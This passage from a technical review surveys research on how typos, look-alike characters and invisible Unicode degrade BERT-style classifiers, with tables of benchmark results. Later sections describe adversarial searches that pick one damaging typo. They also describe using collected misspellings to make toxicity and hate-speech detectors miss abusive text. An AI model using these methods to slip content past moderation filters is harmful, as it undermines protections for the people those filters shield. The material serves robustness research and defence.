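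These figures come from words in real sentences. When Garí Soler and colleagues removed the sentences, the correlation for single-meaning nouns fell from 0.44–0.49 to 0.24–0.29 if one word was split, but only from 0.52 to around 0.4 if both were whole. The representations of split words also improved more than those of whole words as they passed through BERT's layers. The CoLeS probe tested isolated words, without the context that split words especially need, so it probably overstates the damage that a typo does in a full sentence.

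In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of splitting a word from the effect of wrong letters. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a text-generating model larger than BERT, and chose words that are single tokens for it. They split some words without changing a letter, as in "ca" and "ts" for "cats", and introduced typos in others. They then checked at each layer whether the vector of the last piece was closest to the vocabulary entry for the original word. At the best layer, it was for more than 80% of the artificially split words but only about 40% of the misspelled ones. Unfamiliar splits are therefore a fairly small problem for this model, and most of the difficulty comes from the wrong letters.

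BERT has about a sixtieth of the parameters, so these percentages don't carry over to it, though the mechanism might. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) copied internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which parts of the network reassemble a split word. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines that signal with the last piece's vector. They found these two steps in all twelve models they tested.

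Some splits preserve a word's meaning and others don't, for reasons that have little to do with how a person would divide the word. Llama 2 processes "ad" plus "vanced" almost exactly as it does "advanced". Given "advance" plus "d", it appears to process the "d" as the start of a new word, and predicts continuations such as "raft".

Reassembling split words took one to five layers in models that encode relative positions by rotating their vectors, and five to ten in models that, like BERT, learn a separate vector for each position. If BERT's encoder works the same way, reassembling words could take up a large part of its twelve layers.

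### What token vectors encode about spelling

To map "inspird" to "inspire", a network needs information about which letters its tokens contain. BERT's input does not include this information, but pretraining puts some of it into the token vectors.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained small classifiers to decide from a token's vector alone whether the token contains a given letter. They reported F1 scores of 77 for uncased BERT, 86 for RoBERTa and 94 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter text generator. Random vectors scored about 50. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, say these figures are too high, pointing out that they match the results for the letter z alone. Over the whole alphabet, and with tokens of equal length in both classes, they measured 67% accuracy for uncased BERT, compared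 with 50% for guessing, but did not retest RoBERTa.

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, set a harder task by training a small network to write out a token's full spelling from its vector. Using RoBERTa-Large's vectors, the network correctly spelled 32% of the tokens it had not seen in training. This fell to 18% when they removed related words from the training examples, so that the network could not infer the spelling of "diving" from "diver". With random vectors, it was 0%.

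Information about a word's letters gets into the vectors indirectly. Kaushal and Mahowald note that most English adverbs contain a y, so a vector that marks a word as an adverb also contains some information about its letters. They also suggest that a model benefits from learning that different splits of the same word belong together, including splits caused by misspellings. In a small text generator trained by Sato and Sasano, letters were easiest to detect in short tokens, with 80% accuracy for tokens of up to three letters and 62% for those of seven or more. If BERT is similar, its vectors contain more about the letters of "ins" and "##rd" than about those of "inspire", the word it would need to match them to.

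A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe is a separate network trained to extract letters, whereas fine-tuning on sentiment labels does not reward comparing the spellings of tokens. Even models that can spell have trouble using that ability. Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* that Llama 3 could spell out 94% of its tokens on request, although the token vectors reliably contained only the first letter and the rest emerged in later layers. They note that such models often fail when asked for a single letter at a given position.

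Itzhak and Levy also tested whether more spelling information would help a model during pretraining. They trained a set of token vectors until a probe could spell 93.5% of unseen tokens from them, then started a new RoBERTa from these vectors. After 1,000 of about 16,000 training steps, this model had practically the same error at filling in masked words as one started from random vectors. By contrast, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports consistent gains from building spelling into the token vectors, including on benchmarks that have little to do with spelling. Itzhak and Levy trained on Wikipedia, where their model had few misspellings to use the spelling information on, so it might still have helped with typos.

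## Random-noise tests: the average damage done by typos

The probes mostly tested single words. In a full text, the words around a typo may be enough for the classifier to predict the right label, so only tests on full texts show how much accuracy it loses. The tests below use random errors, so their results measure average-case robustness.

### Error rates per character and per word

Some experimenters set the share of characters that change, and others set the share of words. These rates are not comparable. If every character changes with probability ε, a word of n letters stays intact with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The share of n-letter words with at least one error is therefore

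1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each character is corrupted independently with probability ε = 0.1, 27% of three-letter words, 41% of five-letter words and 65% of ten-letter words will be misspelled. A "10% error rate" can therefore mean one misspelled word in ten if the rate is per word, or about four in ten five-letter words if it is per character. Character noise corrupts long words more often than short ones, and long words are more likely to carry the content of a sentence.

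### Early tests on BERT and RoBERTa

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, tested BERT because they were building a system that screens job applicants over WhatsApp, where typos are common. They replaced random characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard in three datasets: SST-2, the longer IMDB film reviews, and STS-B, which contains sentence pairs that people scored for similarity. The table gives uncased BERT's F1 scores for the reviews and its correlations with the human scores for the pairs. The second column converts the error rate with the formula above.

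| Characters changed | Five-letter words affected | IMDB | SST-2 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

With 2.5% of the characters changed, BERT lost three points on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. At 15%, its score on IMDB was close to chance. The larger drop on IMDB is surprising, because reviewers usually give their verdict several times in a long review. One possible reason is that typos split words into more tokens, which pushes the end of a long review past BERT's 512-token limit.

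Kumar and colleagues added the errors before splitting the data into training and test sets, so BERT was also fine-tuned on misspelled text. The losses therefore can't come from a mismatch between clean fine-tuning text and noisy test text, though BERT's pretraining text was still much cleaner than the text in both sets. The researchers didn't fine-tune a second BERT on clean text, so the experiment doesn't show how much the noisy training helped. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* used clean training text to compare BERT with a model that processes text as images.

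Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, also fine-tuned models on clean text and added errors only to the test sets. They compared the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa with XLNet, a relative of BERT, and ELMo, an older network that builds each word's vector from its characters. When the task was to sort questions into 50 types, a single character-level change per question lowered BERT's score by an average of 15.8 points from 90.4 and RoBERTa's by 17.1 points from 93.1, across seven kinds of change. ELMo lost only 8.8 points, but it started lower, at 84.8, so it and RoBERTa both ended at 76.0.

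These losses look too large to be the typical effect of one wrong letter. BERT's score on film reviews fell 17.4 points in this experiment. It fell only three points on SST-2 when Kumar and colleagues changed 2.5% of the characters, or two to three letters in a 100-character sentence. Their BERT had seen misspelled text during fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference. The losses also barely grew with more errors. Four changes per question lowered BERT's score by 18.3 points, only 2.5 more than one change did. If each change had an independent chance of causing a mistake, four would have lowered the score by nearly 50 points. Either BERT misclassifies some texts after any change but can handle several changes in the rest, or part of the loss has a cause other than the wrong letters.

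People had little trouble with the same errors. Moradi and Samwald showed 20 participants altered texts next to the originals. For the character-level changes and three mild word-level ones, such as a repeated word, the participants judged 94% of the altered texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. For deleted words, synonyms, negations and reordered words, that figure was 39%, and 49% of the texts no longer made sense. Moradi and Samwald corrected the labels or removed bad examples for deleted words, synonyms and negations, but not for reordered words. BERT's drop to 74.5 on reordered questions therefore includes both real errors and cases where the original label no longer applied.

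### Dropped words and random characters

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) asked whether different models lose performance at the same rate. They tested nine sentence-embedding models, five of them built on BERT. These networks are trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The researchers computed the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors in each STS-B pair, then measured the rank correlation ρ between these similarities and the human scores.

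In one condition they replaced each character with a random one with probability ε, and in another they deleted each word with probability ε. They repeated this at 13 noise levels between 0 and 0.5 and fitted the curve

ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

where k is the decay rate and A is the share of the score that noise can destroy. A was about 1 for all nine models, so the score simply decays exponentially.

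The decay rates of the nine models were almost identical when words were missing (1.41 to 1.57), but much higher and more varied under character noise (5.68 to 8.70). At ε = 0.1, the models kept 87–89% of their clean score with missing words and 51–63% with random characters. The spread between models was also larger for keyboard typos, swapped letters and errors typical of scanned text than for missing words. In a search task with errors only in the queries, the models kept 92–97% of their performance with 10% of the words missing and 56–77% with 10% of the characters changed.

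Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenisation. They used token-edit distance to measure how much each edit changes the tokens. This distance is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that separate two tokenised texts. BERT's tokeniser splits the typo "inspird" into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd", which is a distance of three from the single token "inspire" (one replacement and two insertions). Deleting the word is a distance of one. The average distance was 2.7 to 3.7 for one character edit and 1.0 to 1.7 for one word deletion.

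### Separating the number of edits from their effect

At the same ε, character noise alters many more words than word deletion does. At a rate of 10%, word deletion removes ten of a hundred five-letter words, while character noise misspells 41. When ε is small, character noise affects about 5ε of the words, so dividing its decay rates by five expresses them per word. This gives 1.14 to 1.74, a range that includes the decay rates for word deletion.

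The scores at ε = 0.1 provide a second check. With a decay rate of 1.5, deleting 41% of the words should leave e^(−1.5 × 0.41), or about 54%, of the clean score. The models kept 51–63% of their clean scores when 41% of the words were misspelled.

By this estimate, a misspelling does about as much damage as deleting the word. The fourfold to sixfold gap between the decay rates arises mainly because character noise affects more words. The per-word result is still poor, since people can read most misspelled words. The estimate is rough because it treats all words as five letters long. Character noise is more likely to hit long words, which tend to matter more, so a misspelling may do somewhat less harm than deleting the same word.

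The same correction applies to token-edit distance. Tao and colleagues report that character noise at ε = 0.1 changes 6 to 10 times as many tokens as deleting words at the same rate. Character noise also affects 4.1 times as many words, so the last column below divides the token ratio by 4.1.

| Tokeniser | Distance per token, words deleted | Distance per token, characters changed | Ratio | Ratio per affected word |
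|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (BERT's type) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| SentencePiece (T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| Byte-pair encoding (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 | 1.5 |

A misspelled word thus changes about twice as many tokens as a deleted one, but the damage to the score is similar. This fits another measurement by Tao and colleagues, in which a deletion shifts the sentence vector about three times as far as a character edit that changes the same number of tokens. Counting tokens therefore overstates the harm of a typo, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that token-edit distance does not explain everything.

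### How much the tokeniser explains

A model that reads single characters can't suffer from fragmentation, so Tao and colleagues gave one such encoder, CANINE, the same sentence-similarity training as BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. With 10% of the characters changed, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the other three kept 49–55% (mean 53%). All four did about equally well when words were missing.

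On the curve for deleted words, a score of 53% corresponds to a text with 42% of its words missing, almost exactly the share that the noise had misspelled. CANINE's 70% corresponds to 24% missing. A misspelled word therefore helped the three subword models little more than a missing word would have, while for CANINE it kept perhaps 40% of its usefulness.

CANINE, which reads characters instead of subwords, lost 30 points rather than 47, a reduction of about a third. This is the most direct evidence in these tests that subword tokenisation makes typos worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the tokeniser's effect, because CANINE also differs from the other models in architecture and pretraining. Its 30-point loss shows that a model can have trouble with misspelled words even when a tokeniser doesn't fragment them.

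Models with the same tokeniser also differ from each other. Tao and colleagues found that the five models built on BERT had decay rates under character noise from 7.21 to 8.70, about half the range across all nine models. The spread in decay rates is smaller within groups, falling from 14.2% of the mean across all nine models to 8.6% among those that use BERT's tokeniser, and to 5.6% among the MiniLM models, small networks whose two versions have nearly the same design. But models in the same group often share a design or a developer as well as a tokeniser, so the tokeniser may not be the only reason they are more alike.

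Another experiment changed blocks of neighbouring characters instead of scattered ones. As the blocks grew from one character to twelve, the token-edit distance fell by half and the spread between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. The number of changed characters stayed the same, but larger blocks also affect fewer words, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fragmentation either.

Kumar and colleagues tried to fix the problem by replacing BERT's tokeniser with one that splits only at spaces. Every word missing from the vocabulary, including every ordinary misspelling, then became an unknown token. The correlation on STS-B was lower at every noise level, for example 0.41 instead of 0.65 with 10% of the characters changed. The correlation on clean text also fell, from 0.89 to 0.69, because correctly spelled words such as "communicates" became unknown too. Relative to these clean scores,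 the new tokeniser did worse at 10% noise but slightly better at 5% and 15%, so the test doesn't settle whether misleading fragments or unknown tokens do more harm.

### The effect of the training objective

The nine sentence-embedding models had all been trained to place similar sentences close together. To find out whether this training explains why they respond similarly to missing words, Tao and colleagues took eight encoders that had not had it: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, DeBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, XLNet and the encoder half of T5. These encoders' decay rates for missing words ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. They then trained all eight on the same 50,000 sentence pairs, in which the first sentence entails the second. The training pulls the vectors of a pair together and pushes those of unrelated sentences apart.

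Afterwards the rates were between 1.41 and 1.57, the same range as for the first nine models. With 20% of the words missing, BERT kept 73% of its score, DistilBERT 74%, RoBERTa 75% and DeBERTa 76%. Architecture and pretraining made almost no difference here. Under character noise, the same training reduced the spread between models from 29.7% to 13.0%, but clear differences remained.

The decay rates don't transfer directly to a fine-tuned classifier. A similarity score changes with any shift in a sentence vector, while a predicted class changes only when the shift is large enough to give another class the highest score. Fine-tuning on sentiment labels also encourages different properties than training on sentence pairs does. The experiment does show that further training can strongly change how an encoder responds to noise, so tests of raw pretrained encoders are a poor guide to how fine-tuned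 classifiers behave.

Training on misspelled text made BERT moderately more robust to typos. Tao and colleagues trained two copies of BERT on sentence pairs, but for one copy they replaced half of the pairs with a clean sentence and a misspelled version of it. That copy had a decay rate of 6.2 under character noise, compared with 8.4 for the other. With 10% of the characters changed, it kept 59% of its score instead of 52%, though it scored slightly lower on clean text. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise lowered the decay rate to 5.8.

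Noisy training gave less consistent results on two text-generating models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved on SST-2 from 83% to 88% with 10% of the characters changed, and from 55% to 74% with 30% changed. On news topics, it got worse at every noise level up to 20% and improved only at 30%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version mostly improved on news topics but got worse on SST-2 at noise levels up to 20%.

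### Real misspellings

Random replacement produces many errors that people rarely make. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a 2025 survey, distinguishes natural misspellings, which people made while writing the text, from hybrid ones, which a program takes from a list of real errors and inserts into clean text. Tests with natural errors are rare because they need a misspelled and a correct version of the same text. In one such test, people retyped questions without being allowed to correct their mistakes. BERT and RoBERTa answered these questions less accurately than the originals, but artificial errors lowered accuracy slightly more on average.

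Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, found a similar difference in 18 text-generating models. Their program imitates human typing, with slips to neighbouring keys and more errors in long words and towards the ends of words. Human judges rated about 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos as natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with typos that ignored the keyboard layout. The models performed better on the more natural typos, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the pretraining text contained similar errors. This fits the idea that a network can learn the meaning of a misspelling it has seen often enough.

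In one test, however, common misspellings did more damage than any other character-level change. When Moradi and Samwald replaced words with misspellings from a Wikipedia list, BERT's score on classifying questions by type fell from 90.4 to 58.4. One of their example questions contains two misspellings, "lenght" and "caostline", so this test may have changed more words per text than the others. The list also contains mostly long words, because people rarely misspell short, common ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a common misspelling does more damage than a random one in the same word.

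Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected errors from Wikipedia's edit history in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish. They looked for edits that replaced one word with another that differed by a single character. They then inserted the wrong versions into test texts, changing 9–15% of the words. Their models included two encoders, multilingual BERT and XLM-R (a multilingual version of RoBERTa).

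On XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 70.6% for multilingual BERT and from 79.9% to 73.7% for XLM-R, averaged over the six languages. On SNIPS, a dataset of short commands classified by purpose, such as playing music, both models' accuracy fell by less than one point from about 99%. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues also tested name recognition, but used artificial typos because Wikipedia's edits contain few misspelled names.

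English had the largest loss on XNLI, at 10.6 points for multilingual BERT. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues note that the English errors fell on verbs about twice as often as those in the other languages they analysed. Some entries in their collection are real words with a different meaning or grammatical form, such as the German "hörten" (heard) in place of "hören" (to hear). Such changes can affect whether one sentence entails another, so part of the loss on XNLI may be justified.

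### Why the loss depends on the task

Dividing the loss by the average number of typos makes tests on texts of different lengths easier to compare. The first two rows below use the English results of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues. The third row uses results from Brom (2026). *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested Laya, a classifier built on a recent multilingual encoder, on requests to a voice assistant. The typos in that test affected 10% of the words, and the requests average about seven words.

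| Task | Model | Typos per text | Points lost | Points lost per typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, 3 classes (XNLI) | multilingual BERT | 3.8 | 10.6 | 2.8 |
| Commands, 7 classes (SNIPS) | multilingual BERT | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Assistant requests, 60 classes (MASSIVE) | Laya, fine-tuned | about 0.7 | 2.4 | about 3.5 |

XNLI examples contained three times as many typos as SNIPS commands, but the loss was almost fourteen times as large, so the number of typos explains only part of the difference. A SNIPS command often contains several clues to its purpose, and because the seven classes are very different, one intact clue may be enough to classify it. In entailment, a single word can decide the answer. When a task has 60 classes, many of them similar, a typo can also damage the only word that distinguishes two of them.

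The loss in Brom's test, from 97.3% to 94.9%, is modest, but it can matter if software acts on the classifier's confidence. Brom used clean requests to set confidence thresholds so that at least 95% of accepted decisions would be correct. With a mixture of typos, missing punctuation and swapped words, accuracy on accepted requests was below 95% in 97% of the English trials and all of the Portuguese ones. The classifier still accepted many of the requests it now got wrong.

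Swapping neighbouring words changed almost nothing in Brom's test. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, found a similar contrast between typos and word swaps in text-generating models not trained on the task. They tested 41 models on 500 voice-assistant requests and compared the 28 that were reasonably accurate on clean text. Typos lowered these models' scores by between 1.3 and 25.9 points, while swapping neighbouring words lowered them by 2.2 points on average and never by more than 6.4.

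Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean requests but lost 11.7 points to typos, while its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost only 1.3. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to robustness, though Ganesh and colleagues generated the errors only once, so a different random draw could change the ranking. A small loss from swapped words is less impressive than a small loss from typos, because swapped words keep their tokens and the purpose of a request such as "alarm an set" is still clear enough.

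Some classifiers appear to tolerate typos almost completely, but the evidence can be weak. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT to detect spam in text messages and reached an accuracy of 98.75%. They then altered a handful of spam messages with digits in place of letters ("netw0rk cust0mer"), extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. DistilBERT still flagged every message that it had recognised as spam before the changes. This test is too small to give a good estimate of the true failure rate, because even ten messages without a failure would be compatible with a rate of one in four.

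One spam message in that test changed class in the opposite direction. DistilBERT missed the original but recognised it as spam once digits replaced some of the letters. Spammers often use such spellings to get past filters, so the classifier may have learned to treat them as a sign of spam. If so, a test on spam can make a classifier look more robust to typos than it would be on film reviews.

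## Worst-case searches: why one chosen typo does more harm than several random ones

A random test tries a few of the typos that could occur in a text, whereas a worst-case search looks for one that makes the classifier fail.

### How a search finds a damaging edit

Most searches repeat the same three steps:

1. Rank the words, or the positions in the text, by their influence on the loss, which is −log p(correct class).
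2. Try a number of edits at the top of the ranking.
3. Keep the edit that raises the loss most. Stop if the class has changed, and otherwise start again from the edited text, up to a fixed number of edits.

Sun and colleagues ranked the words with gradients. If eᵢ is the vector of token i and L is the loss, the token's influence is

‖∂L / ∂eᵢ‖

The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as each of the 768 numbers in a token's vector changes, and its norm combines these rates into one figure. A single backward pass gives this figure for every token. But the gradient predicts the change in loss accurately only for small changes to the vector, and a typo replaces the whole vector with others. The search can therefore use a ranking of tokens by norm to decide where to look, but it still has to try the misspellings one by one.

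### BERT with chosen and random words

In 2020, Sun and colleagues tested uncased BERT on the 872 development sentences of SST. The table gives its accuracy in per cent as the number of typos grows.

| Typos | Most influential word | Random word | Least influential word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 67.1 | 88.1 |
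| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

One typo in the most influential word lowered BERT's score by 23.9 points, more than three typos in random words (18.1 points) and nearly as much as four (25.8 points). One typo in the least influential word lowered it by 1.2 points. Most words in a review are weak evidence of its class, so a random typo usually hits a word that BERT doesn't need to classify the review.

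The true gap is probably larger, because the procedure chose among misspellings even when it picked the word at random. With ten typos in random words, accuracy fell to 39.3%. Truly random typos can't push accuracy that far below chance.

The first column levels off at 53% for a different reason. Sun and colleagues explain that the search keeps returning to the same few words, which already contain typos. They suggest that an attacker would do better to put typos in a mix of influential and random words.

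Of the types of typo, inserted letters hurt least and wrong keys hurt most. Sun and colleagues attribute the greater harm to the unusual strings that wrong keys produce, such as "9wn" for "own".

They also tested whether people notice the typos that mislead BERT. Ten people looked at 100 sentences for three seconds each. With one typo per sentence, they noticed it in about 16 sentences when it was in the most influential word, and in about 20 when it was in the least influential word or a random one. With five typos, they noticed misspellings in 19 sentences when the typos targeted the most influential words, 41 when they targeted the least influential, and 46 when they were placed at random. The least influential words are often very common ones, whose misspellings stand out. In "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", people notice "ut", but BERT's prediction stays the same. The difference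 at five typos may arise partly because the search often puts several typos into one influential word, which leaves fewer misspelled words to notice. The test also measured only whether people saw a typo, not whether they misunderstood the review.

Typos chosen for BERT did much less harm to other networks. Sun and colleagues gave the same misspelled sentences to an older type of network with one vector per word. With one typo, its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.0%, while BERT's fell to 70.3% (69.0% in their main results). Typos that only destroyed evidence in the sentence should have hurt both networks about equally, so much of the damage comes from weaknesses specific to BERT. A search can exploit these weaknesses, while random typos hit them only by chance.

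### Counting the possible typos

A search has many typos to choose from. With lower-case letters only, a word of n letters allows n deletions, 25n replacements, 26(n + 1) insertions and n − 1 swaps of neighbouring letters:

n + 25n + 26(n + 1) + (n − 1) = 53n + 25

This counts a few strings twice, because adding an l before or after an existing l gives the same result. For a seven-letter word, the total is 396.

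Suppose each of these variants changes the predicted class with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99³⁹⁶ ≈ 0.98

A random typo in this word would be harmless 99 times out of 100, but searching for a harmful typo could change the class of 98% of texts.

It is unrealistic to treat the variants' effects as independent, because all the variants share the rest of the sentence and many share tokens. For example, BERT's tokeniser splits both "inspird" and "inspirf" into pieces that start with "ins". A review full of praise may keep its label under every variant, while a borderline one may change label under dozens. At the extreme, 1% of texts would change label under every variant and the others under none, so a search could change the labels of only 1% of texts.

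If we don't assume independence, we can only bound the share of texts whose class a search can change. Let N be the number of variants per text and p the share of variants that change the class, averaged over all texts. The share of texts then lies between p and the smaller of 1 and Np. With p = 1% and N = 396, that range is 1% to 100%. Even if only one variant in 396 were harmful, every text could have one. A good result in a random test is therefore very weak evidence about the worst case.

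### Searching the whole text

Sun and colleagues limited each step to one word, but Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched the whole text in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. A text of m characters has 2m + 1 places for an edit, which are the m characters and the m + 1 gaps before, between and after them. With an alphabet of a characters, there are at most (a + 1)(2m + 1) ways to make one edit, and the number grows exponentially with the number of edits. Their search, Charmer, first tests how much an edit at each place changes the loss, then tries every character at the 20 most promising places.

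They ran it on publicly available classifiers. The table gives the share of correctly labelled texts whose predicted class the search changed, with the average number of edits in brackets. In tasks with two texts, the search edited only the second.

| Data set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% (1.5) | 99.5% (1.8) |
| MNLI | 100% (1.1) | 100% (1.2) |
| RTE | 97.0% (1.6) | 97.2% (1.6) |
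| AG-News (news topics) | 98.5% (3.7) | 96.9% (3.7) |

On SST-2, a single edit was enough to make BERT mislabel 64% of the sentences it had labelled correctly. BERT's accuracy on clean text was 92.4%, so its accuracy under the worst single edit was at most 33%, less than half of what Sun and colleagues found with their narrower search. News items needed more edits, probably because they are longer and contain several clues to their topic. RoBERTa did only slightly better than BERT, although it was pretrained on ten times as much text.

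Some of these edits may change the meaning. Charmer can delete spaces, for example, which can turn "a moral film" into "amoral film". Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked similarity with a sentence encoder, not human judges. But they also ran the search under a stricter rule that protected short words and the first and last letters of longer ones, and allowed only one edit per word and only lower-case letters. The search still changed the predicted class of 97% of the SST-2 sentences, with 1.9 edits on average, so changes of meaning can't explain most of the failures. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) also forbade edits that create a new English word when they trained the text encoder of a model that matches captions to images.

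### Misspellings that people have written

A search can choose typos that few people make. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, used a standard attack program to misspell five offensive words, and found that only about half of the misspellings had been used by at least 50 Reddit users.

They therefore collected more than 600,000 misspellings from 18 million sentences, many from hateful or insulting posts. Their program used sound and spelling to match each misspelling to the intended word, for example "republikan" to "republican". The search then replaced each influential word with whichever of its collected misspellings most reduced the probability of the correct class.

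The search targeted BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. Using only the collected misspellings, it made BERT miss 71–82% of the abusive texts it had originally recognised, and RoBERTa 78–93%. When Le and colleagues added machine-made typos, the average success rate was about 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa, even though other programs first removed accents, converted look-alike letters and corrected spelling.

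RoBERTa did worse partly because it distinguishes capitals, so a spelling such as "democRATs" can mislead it but not uncased BERT.

The choice of which words to misspell mattered more than how realistic the misspellings were. Le and colleagues also tested Perspective, a widely used service for detecting toxic comments. Its precision was 0.95 on clean text. When they put collected misspellings in random places, precision fell to 0.90 with a quarter of each text altered and 0.82 with half altered. It fell to 0.12 when they used a search that chose which words to alter and also drew on machine-made typos.

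### From the worst case to ordinary typing

A successful search proves that the class of a particular text depends on a detail that should not matter. An ordinary user, unlike a spammer, types only one version and does not choose the typo for its effect. If q(v) is the probability that the user types version v of a text, the risk of an error is

Σ q(v), summed over all versions v that the classifier gets wrong

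A worst-case search can show that a harmful typo exists, but not how likely people are to make it. If one of the 396 variants of a word is harmful and all are equally likely, a typo in that word causes an error about 0.25% of the time. Real typos are not equally likely, so a harmful variant produced by a common typing slip poses a much greater risk than one with a stray symbol. Estimating the risk requires a sample of what people type.

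A failed search doesn't prove that a text is safe, because a better search might find an edit that changes the classifier's prediction. Only a proof that covers every allowed edit can show that the text is safe.

### Proofs that cover every edit

Researchers call such a proof a certificate. Worst-case accuracy is at least the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate, while a search gives an upper limit.

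In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) calculated how many character edits are guaranteed not to change the class predicted by small convolutional networks. These networks are an older design and here read single characters through a sliding window. Let g(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If one character edit can change g by at most G, then fewer than g(x)/G edits cannot change the class. They calculated G from the network's weights. For single edits, they also tested every variant, up to 33,742 for one SST-2 sentence. Allowing only neighbouring keys, as an earlier study did, would have reduced that maximum to 206.

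The table shows per cent accuracy after one edit, for the version of the network with the best clean accuracy on each data set.

| Data set | Clean | After Charmer's search | After trying every variant | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 38.8 |
| SST-2 | 70.0 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 14.6 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 31.4 |

Charmer found nearly every text whose classification a single edit could change, so its result on these networks is almost exactly the worst case. The certified figures are much lower because G is a pessimistic estimate, calculated as if every layer amplified the edit as much as it could.

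These certificates also require training that keeps G small, which lowers accuracy. With ordinary training, the same design reached 86–89% on SST-2, but none of its predictions could be certified.

The method does not cover BERT because it cannot bound the effect of a tokeniser. Standard attention also has no finite G that holds for all inputs.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, certified a modified RoBERTa classifier by deleting words. The program makes thousands of copies of a text and deletes each word in each copy with probability p, for example 0.9. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on such thinned-out texts, classifies the copies, and the most frequent class wins. If someone alters r words, all of them are missing from a share pʳ of the copies, and those copies look exactly as they would have without the changes. The winner's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 −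 pʳ, and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. If the shares were μ₁ and μ₂, the class is safe as long as

μ₁ − μ₂ > 2(1 − pʳ)

With p = 0.9 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the guarantee holds for up to five altered words. A word counts as one change however many typos it contains, unless a typo adds or removes a space. Because the program estimates the vote shares from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

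On IMDB, the guarantee covered at least two words for half of the reviews, and accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 93.5% for ordinary RoBERTa. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deleted a larger share of the words in longer texts, which raised the average guarantee from 2.35 to 2.86 words, with an accuracy of 88.0%. The reviews average 231 words, so the guarantee covers little more than 1% of a typical review.

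The method works less well on short texts, because deleting 90% of a 20-word sentence leaves about two words. Its guarantee also covers more than typos. If it covers a change to any one word, the class must stay the same whether "thrilling" becomes "thriling" or "dull". Huang and colleagues point out that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, and in such a text a guarantee against over-sensitivity would make the classifier under-sensitive.

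## Tests with invisible characters, look-alike letters and accents

A misspelling nearly always changes the tokens these models receive. Unusual Unicode characters sometimes don't, because the tokeniser's clean-up can reverse the change to the text. When it can't, testing is the only way to find out how much accuracy the classifier loses.

### Invisible characters

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds of change that a reader can't see or will hardly notice:

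- Invisible characters, namely the zero-width space and the two zero-width joiners.
- Look-alike letters from other scripts.
- Direction controls, which Unicode provides for mixing scripts such as English and Arabic. They can make the screen show letters in a different order from the one in which the computer stores them.
- Hidden letters, which the screen doesn't show because a backspace character follows them in the stored text.

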